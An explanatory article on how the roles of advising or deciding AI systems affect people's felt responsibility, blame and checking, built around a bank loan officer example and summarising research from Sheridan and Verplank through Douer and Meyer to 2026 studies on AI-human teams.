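# Felt responsibility and checking when an AI advises or decides

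## What does it mean for an AI to advise or to decide?

An AI system advises when it recommends a course of action and a person makes the decision. It decides when it makes the decision itself and people at most monitor it or step in. Hospitals, banks and employers now use AI in both roles. The role may affect how responsible people feel for the outcome, how closely they check the AI's work, and who gets blamed when something goes wrong. Engineers and psychologists were studying such questions about automatic machinery decades before offices began using language models, and economists have studied similar ones about bosses and subordinates.

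"Advise" and "decide" are looser words than they look, though, and a single case helps to pin them down.

### One loan, four arrangements

Suppose a self-employed carpenter asks his bank for a $20,000 loan to buy a van. His file contains tax returns, bank statements, a credit record showing a three-year-old bankruptcy, and the hospital bill that caused the bankruptcy. The bank can divide the work between a loan officer and an AI system in at least four ways.

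The AI can advise by recommending a denial, while the officer reads the file herself and decides. It can review the officer's decision by comparing it with the file and raising any objection before the letter goes out. It can decide subject to approval, which means it chooses a denial and drafts the letter, and the officer clicks yes or no. She is then an approver, a person who accepts or rejects what the AI has already decided or produced. Or the AI can decide alone and send the letter.

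| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Who acts last | Who can stop the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises | AI and officer both read the file | Officer | Officer |
| AI reviews | Officer reads the file first, then the AI does | Officer, after reading the AI's objections | Officer |
| AI decides, officer approves | AI reads the file; officer sees the decision, and the file if she opens it | Officer, with a yes or no | Officer, until she clicks yes |
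| AI decides alone | AI | AI | Nobody, unless the bank adds an appeal or an off switch |

Small details can move a case from one row to another. The officer still makes the final decision if the reviewing AI's objection only appears on her screen, but the AI has a veto if the bank's software holds the letter until she satisfies the objection, whatever the bank calls the arrangement. The approver's position also depends heavily on whether she has the time, or any reason, to open the file.

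### Scales of automation

Engineers rank arrangements like these by degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Here is the condensed form that later became standard, with the loan officer as the operator.

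| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the officer does all the work |
| 2 | Lists every option (approve, deny, lend less, ask for a guarantor) |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few options |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the officer approves |
| 6 | Gives the officer a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the officer |
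| 8 | Carries it out, and informs her only if she asks |
| 9 | Carries it out, and informs her only if its program selects the case for her attention |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no part for the officer |

The advising AI is at level 4, the AI with an approver is at level 5, and the AI that decides alone is somewhere from 7 to 10, depending on what it tells the officer afterwards. The step from 5 to 6 deserves more attention than its size on the scale suggests, because at level 6 the letter goes out even if the officer is at lunch, without waiting for her approval.

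In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. At the bank, the stages would be collecting the carpenter's records, estimating his chance of default, deciding whether to approve the loan, and sending the letter with or without the money. If software that only advises the officer collects and analyses the records, and its summary leaves out the hospital bill, it has influenced her decision even though she chooses freely. A scale that covers only the choosing stage would miss that influence and still rate her as firmly in charge.

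The reviewing AI does not fit naturally into any of the ten levels. From level 2 upwards, the human responds to something the computer produces, but a reviewing AI responds to the human.

A bigger omission is the officer's situation. A level of automation specifies who may do what, but not whether the officer understands the case, how many other cases are waiting, how hard it is for her to disagree, or who will come to her with questions afterwards. Jamieson and Skraaning, who work in the field that produced the scales, made a similar criticism in a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber. They agreed with him that models of automation based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that more than information processing probably determines the results. The levels are still a decent vocabulary for describing designs, but they are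 a poor basis for predicting what the officer will do.

### The right to decide, and who really decides

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their model has a superior, a subordinate and several possible projects, at least one of them very bad for each party. The superior has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, the subordinate has probability e, and learning takes effort for both. A superior who knows what the projects are worth picks her favourite. One who doesn't know accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing without that knowledge could turn out much worse. The subordinate therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − E) × e, even though he has no formal authority.

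The 1997 model contains only people, but it applies fairly well to the officer and the AI. If the officer has time to understand one file in ten, and the AI has a definite recommendation for 95 files in 100, then the AI's choice goes through unexamined in 0.9 × 0.95 of cases, or about 86%. The officer has only formal authority in those cases.

An officer who rubber-stamps isn't necessarily being lazy. In Aghion and Tirole's model, rubber-stamping is the best choice for an uninformed superior whose subordinate's aims are close enough to hers. Overload and urgency make it more likely because they leave her less time to become informed. A high approval rate by itself is therefore weak evidence of whether an officer checks the files. An officer who reads every file and agrees with every recommendation produces the same record as one who approves them all unread. To tell them apart, the bank would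 have to find out what each does with a bad recommendation.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to the choice that the bank faces: should the human or the AI have the final decision? In their version the AI learns the right answer with probability E at no cost in effort, while the human has to work for her knowledge. Let b be what the officer gains when her own preferred option wins, and let β be the fraction of b that she still gets when the bank's preferred option wins. The value to her of learning about the case is then:

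- (1 − Eβ) × b if she has the final decision;
- (1 − E) × b if the AI has it.

When the AI has the final decision, what the officer learns matters only if the AI finds no answer. When she has the final decision, she can also use what she learns to replace the AI's answer with one she prefers. Since β is at most 1, she never works less when she decides, and she usually works more. Athey and colleagues describe the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel" when the AI has authority. If the AI finds the answer 80% of the time, the officer has β = 0.5 and b = 1, and her effort cost is e²/2, she learns the case with probability 0.6 when she decides and 0.2 when the AI decides.

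If β is 1, however, the officer wants exactly what the bank wants, and her effort is 0.2 either way. In this model, then, giving the officer the last word increases her effort only to the extent that she disagrees with the bank. A good AI reduces her effort even when it only advises, and the bank may even prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, to keep her working. The model is theoretical and leaves out felt responsibility, but it gives a reason to expect that formal authority and the quality of the AI will both affect how hard people look.

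The role label, which is what people call the AI (a tool, a colleague, an employee), is separate from both kinds of authority. A bank could call its system a "loan assistant" and let it deny applications overnight with no human present, or call it a "digital underwriter" and have officers often overrule it.

### Five things that "responsible" can mean

Now suppose the officer is an approver. She clicks yes after ten seconds, the bank turns the carpenter down, and he loses a contract he needed the van for. Later the bank discovers that the AI gave no weight to the hospital bill. Who was responsible?

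Causal responsibility is how much a person's own contribution determined the outcome. The officer's share looks small because she only added a click to a decision that was otherwise complete, but her refusal would have stopped the letter, so measuring her share takes some care. Felt responsibility is how far she believes the outcome is hers to answer for, and it need not match her causal responsibility. She may attribute the outcome to the system and think little of it, or she may be troubled by her part in it.

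Accountability is the expectation of having to explain one's conduct to someone who can reward or punish it. The officer is accountable for her ten seconds if the branch manager asks about a sample of approvals every month, but not if no one ever asks, even when the decision was entirely her own. Blame is other people's judgement that someone is at fault for a bad outcome. The carpenter will quite possibly blame the officer, since she is the only person at the bank he has met. Legal liability, the legal duty to pay for a harm or otherwise put it right, would more often fall on the bank, as the lender. So the officer can have little causal responsibility for the denial and no legal liability, yet still get most of the carpenter's blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control.

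Jobs like this existed before AI. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how automation had, over about fifteen years, created more and more jobs that combine very high responsibility with very little to do. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discussed the classic approach to automating industrial processes, which leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. At the bank, the machine handles the ordinary files, and the officer is there for abnormal ones like the carpenter's, where a hospital bill led to the bankruptcy.

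### Checking, and how it fails

Whether the officer catches the mistake depends on whether she checks the AI's output by comparing it with other evidence before accepting it. Checking differs from vigilance, which is sustained attention to rare signals that something is wrong. An advising AI gives the officer an occasion to check each time she receives a file. If the AI decides alone while she watches a feed of its decisions, she has to stay vigilant through hours of sound decisions to catch perhaps one bad one.

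Automation bias is using a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the officer overlooks a forged payslip that the AI also missed. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it, as when the officer denies the carpenter's loan even though the hospital bill is in the file.

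The word "available" matters there because an officer who cannot open the file has no evidence to weigh against the recommendation. If she goes along with a bad denial, we learn about the bank's design, not her biases. Experiments on automation bias mostly give people the evidence and measure whether they use it, but people in real workplaces don't always have it.

### Three arrangements at work

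For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States at their workplaces, for about an hour and a half each, and had them demonstrate the AI systems they used. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in what the study calls management, a group that ranged from crew members at chain outlets to a recruiting director. For every system, the researchers asked who issued the consequential decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it, and who bore the consequences when it failed. They found three roles, which they named assistant, arbiter and manager.

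In healthcare, the AI assisted doctors by flagging anomalies on scans or suggesting diagnoses. The doctors made the final decision and were responsible for it. They wanted the AI to help with checking. One radiologist wanted it to indicate when its performance might be limited, for example by the thickness of the image slices.

In the management group, the AI set the default. Some systems drew up schedules, and someone came to check whether the crew followed them. Others were decision-support software, which only made recommendations. The recruiting director used one of these. He could depart from its recommendations but would have to explain himself to his team, and he said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

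On the ten-level scale, his software and the doctors' would both be at about level 4. A human in each workplace had the right to overrule the system, but a doctor who did so was doing her ordinary job, while a recruiter had to justify it. This is probably the study's best example of what a scale of authority misses, and of how little can be inferred from a label like "decision support". The crews' system, by contrast, had more formal authority over them than real authority. One member said that they followed the schedule for a while after each inspection and then gradually went back to doing as they liked.

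Finance is the case that matters most for responsibility. There, automated underwriting systems approved or denied loans, and bankers and loan officers passed the decisions on to customers. The AI decided alone, but a person still had to face the customer. Lee and colleagues call that person the "explainer-of-record". One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could offer them only an apology, because the system's output was little more than "no" or "refer with caution".

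The researchers call this accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after authority over those outcomes has shifted, partly or fully, to the AI. They use "accountability" broadly, to cover having to justify a decision, explain it or absorb its consequences. A customer usually can't reward or punish a loan officer, so some of what they describe is closer to exposure to blame than to accountability in the narrower sense. The asymmetry is also a reason to distrust scales that classify AI agents by the user's role, because an observer who must face the customer has a very different job from one who doesn't. Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed such a scale in 2025, with five roles for the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer).

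Sixteen interviews can show that such arrangements exist, but not how common they are. Almost everyone interviewed in each role came from one line of work, so, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the study cannot separate the effect of being an arbiter's messenger from the effect of working in a bank. They also did not interview customers, so the study does not show whom customers blamed.

The finance workers wanted to know which factors had led to a denial and what the customer could change to get a different answer. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance events or natural disasters, where they judged from experience that the system had missed something about the customer. The software gave them few ways to add that information or change the result, and they still had to explain the denial.

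## How much of a joint decision is the human's own?

A loan officer who approves every letter the AI drafts could have stopped any of them, but someone who knew only the AI's choices could have predicted every outcome.

Measures of causal responsibility differ in which of these facts they count. The counterfactual pivotality model gives a person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to other people's actions, needed to make her action decisive. The officer's click is already decisive, so N is 0 and she scores 1. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a measure that gives her 0. They wanted a number that designers could compute before anything went wrong, averaged over all the cases a system might meet.

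### The measure

The measure uses entropy, which information theory uses to quantify how uncertain an outcome is before it is seen. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each. Two outcomes with probabilities of 90% and 10% give 0.47 bits, less than the coin toss because a guess of the likelier outcome would usually be right.

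Douer and Meyer define the human's share of responsibility as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

where H is entropy and Z is the action finally carried out. The Y terms describe the automation: the information it acquired (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis of that information (Yₐ) and the action it selected (Yₛ). The numerator is the uncertainty left in the outcome once we know all of the automation's variables, and the denominator is the total uncertainty in the outcome. When the human has the final say and the automation supplies a single recommendation Y, the formula shrinks to H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

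Suppose the bank's AI recommends approval for half of all applications and the officer decides. She reverses 10% of its recommendations, equally in both directions, so she still approves half of the loans and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict her decision with 90% confidence, which leaves 0.47 bits. Her share is 0.47. Other rates of reversal give these shares:

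| Recommendations reversed | Officer's share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

At 50% the recommendation doesn't help predict the decision, so the officer scores 1. An officer who ignores the AI also scores 1, unless something else connects her decisions with its recommendations. Oddly, an officer who always does the opposite of what the AI recommends (the bottom row) scores 0, the same as one who always complies, because both are equally predictable.

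### What the number misses

The formula doesn't account for whether a decision was right. An officer who reverses a tenth of the recommendations at random scores 0.47, the same as one who reverses exactly the tenth that are wrong. Like a raw approval rate, the measure doesn't distinguish checking from rubber-stamping. An officer who checks every file and rightly agrees with the AI each time scores 0, the same as one who approves every recommendation without opening a file.

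The measure also doesn't account for the stakes. If the officer reverses one recommendation in a thousand, her share is about 0.01, even if it is always the one that would have ruined somebody.

Even an officer who ignores the AI can score below 1. Suppose she never sees the recommendations, and she and the AI each judge 90% of applications correctly, with independent errors. They will agree on 82% of the files because both are usually right. Her share is then 0.68, although the AI had no influence on her. The full formula can lower her score further, because it also conditions on the records that the AI read. If she reads only those same records and applies a fixed rule of her own, the records determine her decision and she scores 0, even where her rule and the AI's disagree.

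Douer and Meyer describe the measure as the human's *unique* contribution, and in that sense some of these results are reasonable. If the officer agreed with every recommendation, the same letters would have gone out without her. She is valuable as a safeguard because of the bad recommendations she would have caught, and a calculation over a long enough period would include some of those. But the period has to be stable, because the probabilities mean little if she is still learning the job or getting tired. The method also suits choices from a short list better than continuous movement, which is why *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) uses a different metric for agents that share a physical space.

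### Why the final say may count for little

Douer and Meyer applied their formula to an autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to engage to a human operator. They used signal detection theory to describe the sensitivity of both the weapon and the operator, meaning their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Targets and non-targets each produce a spread of readings, and the two spreads overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two spreads, measured in standard deviations. A detector with a d′ of 0 is guessing.

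Douer and Meyer assume that the operator combines the machine's classification with his own evidence perfectly, that he knows how good the machine is, and that the errors in his evidence are unrelated to the machine's. If the machine is also set to weigh the possible outcomes as he does, his share of the decision depends heavily on the ratio of their sensitivities. His share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as he is, and it is close to zero beyond three times. If the machine has less than a third of his sensitivity, nearly all of the decision is his. When the two are equally sensitive, his share is 40–60% if both are good detectors and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine gives him little useful information.

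The operator always makes the final decision, but their share in it is small because a rational person mostly defers to a much better judge. Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, since they guarantee the human a role but not influence over the results. This follows from their assumptions if it is a claim about average influence. It doesn't show that the human is useless, because a rare, well-chosen veto hardly changes the average.

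The model gives the same score to an operator who must authorise each engagement and to one who can only abort it, so it does not distinguish level 5 from level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation. The scores are equal only because the model leaves out time, so an operator is never away or too slow to object.

A difference in preferences can restore much of the human's share. Suppose the bank tunes its AI to put avoiding defaults above almost everything else, while the officer thinks turning away a good customer is worse than a default. She should then rely less on its recommendations, even if it predicts defaults better than she does. In the weapon example, with a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, his share rises from under 10% to 40–50% when one of them requires evidence more than ten times as strong as the other does to call something a target. Disagreement between the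 officer and the bank played a similar part in Athey and colleagues' model of effort.

### Testing the predictions on factory inspectors

People may not defer to an automated system as much as a rational operator would. Douer and Meyer (2019) tested this in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* by having 60 Tel Aviv University students play factory quality inspectors. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and had to accept or reject it. Defective items, which made up 40% of the total, tended to be taller than intact ones, but the heights overlapped. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified the item. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

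The researchers could make a student a weak detector (d′ = 1) or a strong one (d′ = 2.3) by changing the overlap. Each student did 100 trials with a weak system, which classified 69% of items correctly, and 100 with a strong system, which classified 87% correctly. The first 50 trials with each system were mainly for practice. The researchers then computed each student's actual share from the student's choices.

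| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

As the model predicted, students consistently contributed more when they were more capable and less when the system was. But weak students with a strong system contributed almost four times as much as predicted. Douer and Meyer treat this as an exception to generally successful predictions. The exception is awkward because their warning about humans in the loop depends on the case where a machine is far more capable than its user.

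The extra human contribution also made decisions worse. With the strong system, weak students reached a combined sensitivity of 2.0, below the system's own 2.3. They would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the coloured square. Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students overestimating their own ability relative to the system's.

In a second experiment, 30 more students, all weak detectors, used two strong systems. One had the same incentives as the students. The other flagged almost every defective item, but also 65% of the intact ones. The model predicts that the student's share rises from 12% with the first system to 73% with this overcautious one, although the two are equally sensitive. Douer and Meyer report that, over the two experiments, the model's predictions correlated strongly with both the measured shares and the students' own ratings.

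### One acts, the other watches

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) added an observer to the experiment. Sixty engineering undergraduates took part in pairs. One student, the actor, did the inspection task while the other, the observer, sat behind and to the right and could see the rectangles, the system's signals, the actor's choices and the results. Every actor was a weak detector. Each pair did 100 trials with the weak system and 100 with the strong one, and half of the pairs used the weak system first. After each system, the two students separately filled in identical questionnaires.

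The actors behaved much like the earlier students. Their measured share was 81% with the weak system, where the model predicted 69%, and 49% with the strong system, where it predicted 12%. The model again correctly predicted the direction of the difference but greatly underestimated how much people would interfere with a superior machine.

Three of the questions were about how far the actor had relied on the system and whether the actor could have done as well without it. Douer and Meyer averaged the answers into a human responsibility score from 1 to 7.

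| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Actors' rating of their own part | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the actors' part | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Both groups rated the actor's contribution lower with the strong system, as the model predicts, but the observers' ratings fell by only 1.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the actors. When asked at the end which system the actor had relied on more, the actors firmly chose the strong one, while the observers favored it only mildly. If we map the seven-point scale evenly onto 0 to 100%, the measured fall from 81% to 49% equals about 1.9 points, close to the actors' 2.0. This conversion is crude, but it supports the researchers' view that the observers gave too little weight to the system.

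The actors made a different mistake by rating themselves as better detectors than the weak system, although their sensitivity was identical. They seem to have taken the system's errors as evidence that it was poor, without drawing the same conclusion about themselves from their own errors. The observers' ratings depended on the order in which they saw the systems. Those who saw the weak system first rated it slightly above the actor, and Douer and Meyer suggest that they were attributing the many bad results to the person. The difference was not statistically significant, so I would not draw strong conclusions from it.

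The questionnaire measures perceived contribution, which is narrower than felt responsibility. A student can report relying on the red square and still believe she is responsible for the mistakes. The 2019 questionnaire came closer to measuring responsibility because it included the statement that "a human remains responsible" when aided by the system. Weak students gave this statement 4.3 out of 7 for the strong system, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap is consistent with people distinguishing their contribution from their responsibility.

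These results all come from students at one university, who judged rectangles and learned at once whether they were right. Defects were also common, and Douer and Meyer expect the human share to fall when defects are rare, because people may then leave the monitoring to the system. The pair experiment didn't have observers assign blame, but Douer and Meyer mention a related study of a factory control room, in which managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified.

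### Judging a single case

The carpenter wants to know about his own denial, not the officer's average share of responsibility. Entropy can't measure responsibility for a single event, because one event has no distribution. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore added two measures for single past events in which the human chose the action.

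One measure is how much of the information behind the decision came from the human. It compares three estimates of the situation: what a rational person would believe from the system's output alone, from the human's evidence alone, and from both together. The closer the combined estimate is to the one from the human's evidence, the larger her share. The other measure is how reasonable her action was, given what she knew. It is e raised to the expected payoff of her action, divided by e raised to the expected payoff of the best available action, so the best action always scores 1.

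In their worked example, a warning system reports a problem. That report alone would put the probability of a problem at 72%, while the operator's own reading alone would put it at 1%. Together they put it at 8%. She ignores the warning, but there is a problem after all. Her share of the information is 79%, and her decision scores 1, the maximum, for reasonableness despite the bad result. This improves on the entropy measure, which cannot distinguish a sound decision from a lucky one.

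The reasonableness score has a technical flaw, though, because it depends on the units used for payoffs. If an officer's choice is worth $100 less than the best one, she scores about 0.90 when the bank counts payoffs in thousands of dollars and almost 0 when it counts them in single dollars.

The formula's treatment of ignorance matters more for approvers. The officer who denied the carpenter's loan after ten seconds got her belief entirely from the AI, so her share of the information is 0. If the AI is usually right and she knew nothing else about the case, agreeing with it was also the best action given what she knew, so she scores 1 for reasonableness. The hospital bill was in a file she could have opened, but the formula starts from the information she had when she clicked and doesn't account for her decision not to look for more.

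## Do people feel less responsible when the AI decides?

An officer who approves whatever the AI decides has no causal responsibility by the entropy measure, but she may still feel responsible for the carpenter's loan. Felt responsibility is a belief, so researchers mostly study it by putting people in charge of a machine, letting something go wrong, and asking them how responsible they feel. Some of these experiments find that people feel less responsible when the AI takes over the decision. Others find that people take more responsibility when their partner is an AI than when it is a colleague. Both results may well be right, because the experiments compare different things.

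### From six options to one

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. In every video the drone got into trouble and a sound signalled that the participant was now in charge. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI either left all six actions selectable or greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always selectable. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would have a failure to judge.

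Afterwards, participants rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. People with one selectable action agreed less than people with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ significantly from each other. On the ten-level scale of automation, felt responsibility held steady while the AI narrowed the list of actions, but dropped when people became approvers, with a single proposal to accept or reject. People with one action also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt that they had known less about what would happen.

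No participant could have prevented the crash on the tenth flight, but those with six options didn't know they were as helpless as those with one. Their sense of responsibility followed the choice they appeared to have rather than their control over the outcome. This is a little worrying, because it suggests that a bank could make its officers feel responsible by leaving a useless alternative on the screen. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices". Their participants seem to have recognized the most obvious one, the option to reject everything. People with one selectable action used that option in only 22 of roughly 700 decisions, and having it did not make them feel as responsible as the other participants.

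The group with one action also made the best and fastest decisions, but its high score was mostly due to the AI, because the single action was correct on all nine flights that counted towards accuracy. More surprisingly, people with two actions did no better than people with six, even though the AI had already removed four bad ones. In this experiment, accuracy improved only when the choice narrowed from two actions to one, which is also when felt responsibility fell.

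The paper is inconsistent about whether the responsibility that people gave up went to the AI. According to the abstract, judgements of the AI's responsibility did not differ between the groups. But the results section reports a significant overall effect on those judgements, with a difference between the groups with one action and six actions, and no effect on judgements of the developer's responsibility. The results section is more reliable, but it describes the difference only as greater variation, so the direction is unclear.

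The main finding also depends on laypeople's online answers to one question about an imaginary crash. Still, the participants were judging their own conduct in a task they had just done, an advantage most studies in this area lack.

### The feeling of having done something

Psychologists study a more basic experience called the sense of agency, the sense of causing one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2020), in *Social Agency as a continuum*, describe it as responsibility for voluntary actions and their effects, by which they mean something closer to authorship than to being answerable. They distinguish a *feeling* of agency, which arises without reflection, from a *judgement* of agency, which comes from thinking about what happened. The officer who clicks yes may feel that she sent the letter and judge, a moment later, that the AI did.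 Studies disagree about how closely the feeling and the judgement are related.

A questionnaire can capture only the judgement, so researchers study the feeling through an illusion called intentional binding. When someone deliberately presses a key and a tone follows, the gap between the two seems shorter than when the same finger movement is involuntary. Researchers ask people to estimate the gap and treat shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

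Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this method with 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them with particular expertise in controlling aircraft. They supervised a simulated flight, and whenever another aircraft appeared in their path, the plane had to change its heading. Someone or something had to choose the new heading, set it with a scroll wheel, and press a button to engage it. The computer took over these steps one at a time:

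| Arrangement | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated the delay each time. After nine trials with one arrangement, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

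The estimates grew longer and the ratings fell at every step down the table. The first three arrangements make the most interesting comparison because the person pressed the same button in all of them, and only the work before the press differed. The sense of agency seems to depend on choosing and preparing an action as well as carrying it out, so a person who only clicks to approve may feel less agency than the click suggests.

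Thirteen people is a small sample, and the estimates did not differ significantly between arrangements at the shortest delay. The longer estimates may also have come from people paying more attention to the time when they had less to do. In the fourth arrangement, people had no action of their own to time, so they estimated the delay from a green light. The spoken ratings did not depend on judging time, and they showed the same decline.

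Berberian and colleagues found a gradual decline, while Faas and colleagues found a sudden one. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper on agency in human–machine interaction, describes another gradual case, in which people's sense of agency was strongest with the most alternatives, weaker with a medium number and weakest with one. One possible reason for the disagreement is that agency and responsibility are different beliefs. A person may feel less in control when choosing between two actions than among six, yet still consider herself fully responsible for the choice. Another possible reason is that Berberian's participants went through all four arrangements and could compare them, while each of Faas's participants saw only one. Someone who has never had six options may not feel restricted by having two.

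### A reviewer in a story

The largest drop in human responsibility comes from a study in which participants rated a fictional reviewer rather than themselves. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) gave each of 300 adults aged 18 to 35 one of three versions of a story about a legal recommendation. In each version, the outcome was inappropriate because the recommendation gave too little weight to mitigating information. Participants then rated the responsibility of the human reviewer and of the AI from 1 to 7.

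| The AI's part in the story | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and organises documents; the reviewer assesses the evidence | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommends, with reasons; the reviewer can inspect the evidence and revise or reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Does most of the analysis; the reviewer looks for obvious procedural errors and confirms | 3.87 | 4.76 |

These ratings are closer to blame than to felt responsibility. A fairly mundane explanation for them is that the three versions differ in who made the mistake. In the top row the reviewer weighed the evidence, so the misjudgement was his, while in the bottom row it was mostly the AI's. Readers who noticed this would produce the same pattern even if they had no particular attitude to AI. Liu and Li also point out that the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and his chances to intervene changed together,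 so the study cannot separate their effects.

To find out why responsibility fell, Liu and Li also asked readers whether the decision seemed to be the reviewer's own and whether he could have inspected, corrected or overridden the AI's work. Both sets of ratings fell as the AI did more, and both were statistically associated with the fall in responsibility. But the answers were already in the story. If it says that the reviewer can reject the recommendation, a reader who then agrees that he can has shown only that they were paying attention. The responsibility score has a milder form of the same problem, because its five items included responsibility for confirming the recommendation and a duty to prevent errors, which both overlap with the reviewer's job as described in the story. Liu and Li acknowledge that their two further sets of questions overlap with the story, and they don't claim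 to have found a mechanism.

### A robot with a title

In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004) varied a partner's rank while keeping the work the same. They had 292 students collect parts in a mock depot with a partner named Chip, who was a man, a robot with a face and clothes, or the same robot in a metal casing. An operator in the next room steered the robot and spoke for it, and he also played the human Chip. Written instructions told each student that Chip was their subordinate, peer or supervisor.

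The student read out a list, Chip said which drawer held each part, and the student put the parts into bins on Chip's tray. Some steps were bound to go wrong, for example because a drawer held too few parts of the right colour. At the end, every pair received the same scores, from 72% to 100% per bin, so that students had both success and failure to account for. The students then answered five questions about their responsibility for the task, such as how much ownership of it they felt.

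Students felt about equally responsible with a human partner (4.81 out of 7) and a robot (4.83). Hinds and colleagues had expected people to feel less responsible when working for a supervisor, but Chip's rank had almost no correlation with felt responsibility (−0.01). Students did blame Chip somewhat more for errors when he outranked them, and gave him slightly less credit for successes. So people can shift blame towards a boss without feeling less responsible, and a study that measured only blame or only felt responsibility could easily mislead us about the other.

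The robot's appearance mattered more than its rank. Students felt more responsible with the metal robot than with the humanlike one, especially when the metal robot was their subordinate. Hinds and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people to treat such a robot as a tool, which can't take responsibility.

The ranks were only labels and gave Chip no real authority. Chip followed the same script throughout, and the students set the pace even when it was supposedly in charge. Students with a "supervisor" did rate their own leadership lower than students with a "subordinate", but only by about one point out of seven. We can learn little from this result about robots that can really give orders. But it does suggest that a label alone, such as a company calling its AI an employee, may have little effect on how responsible people feel.

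### When the partner is an AI instead of a colleague

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with stories about a bank. In each story, a two-member team processed loan applications. The first member was human, and the second was either an AI system or another human. An audit later found the team responsible for an error, but the story did not reveal which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the first member.

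| Participants | Who was in the team | Error | Partner is an AI | Partner is human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | The participant | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 602 | Someone else | Falsified financial information | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| | Someone else | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 296 | The participant | Loans that clients couldn't repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 601 | Someone else | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 |
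| | The participant | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every row, the human gets more of the responsibility when the partner is an AI, by 7 to 13 points. (The paper's overview table gives 65.6 instead of 64.6 for falsified information, which would make the largest gap 14 points, but the regression in the results is consistent with 13.) The severity of the error made no significant difference.

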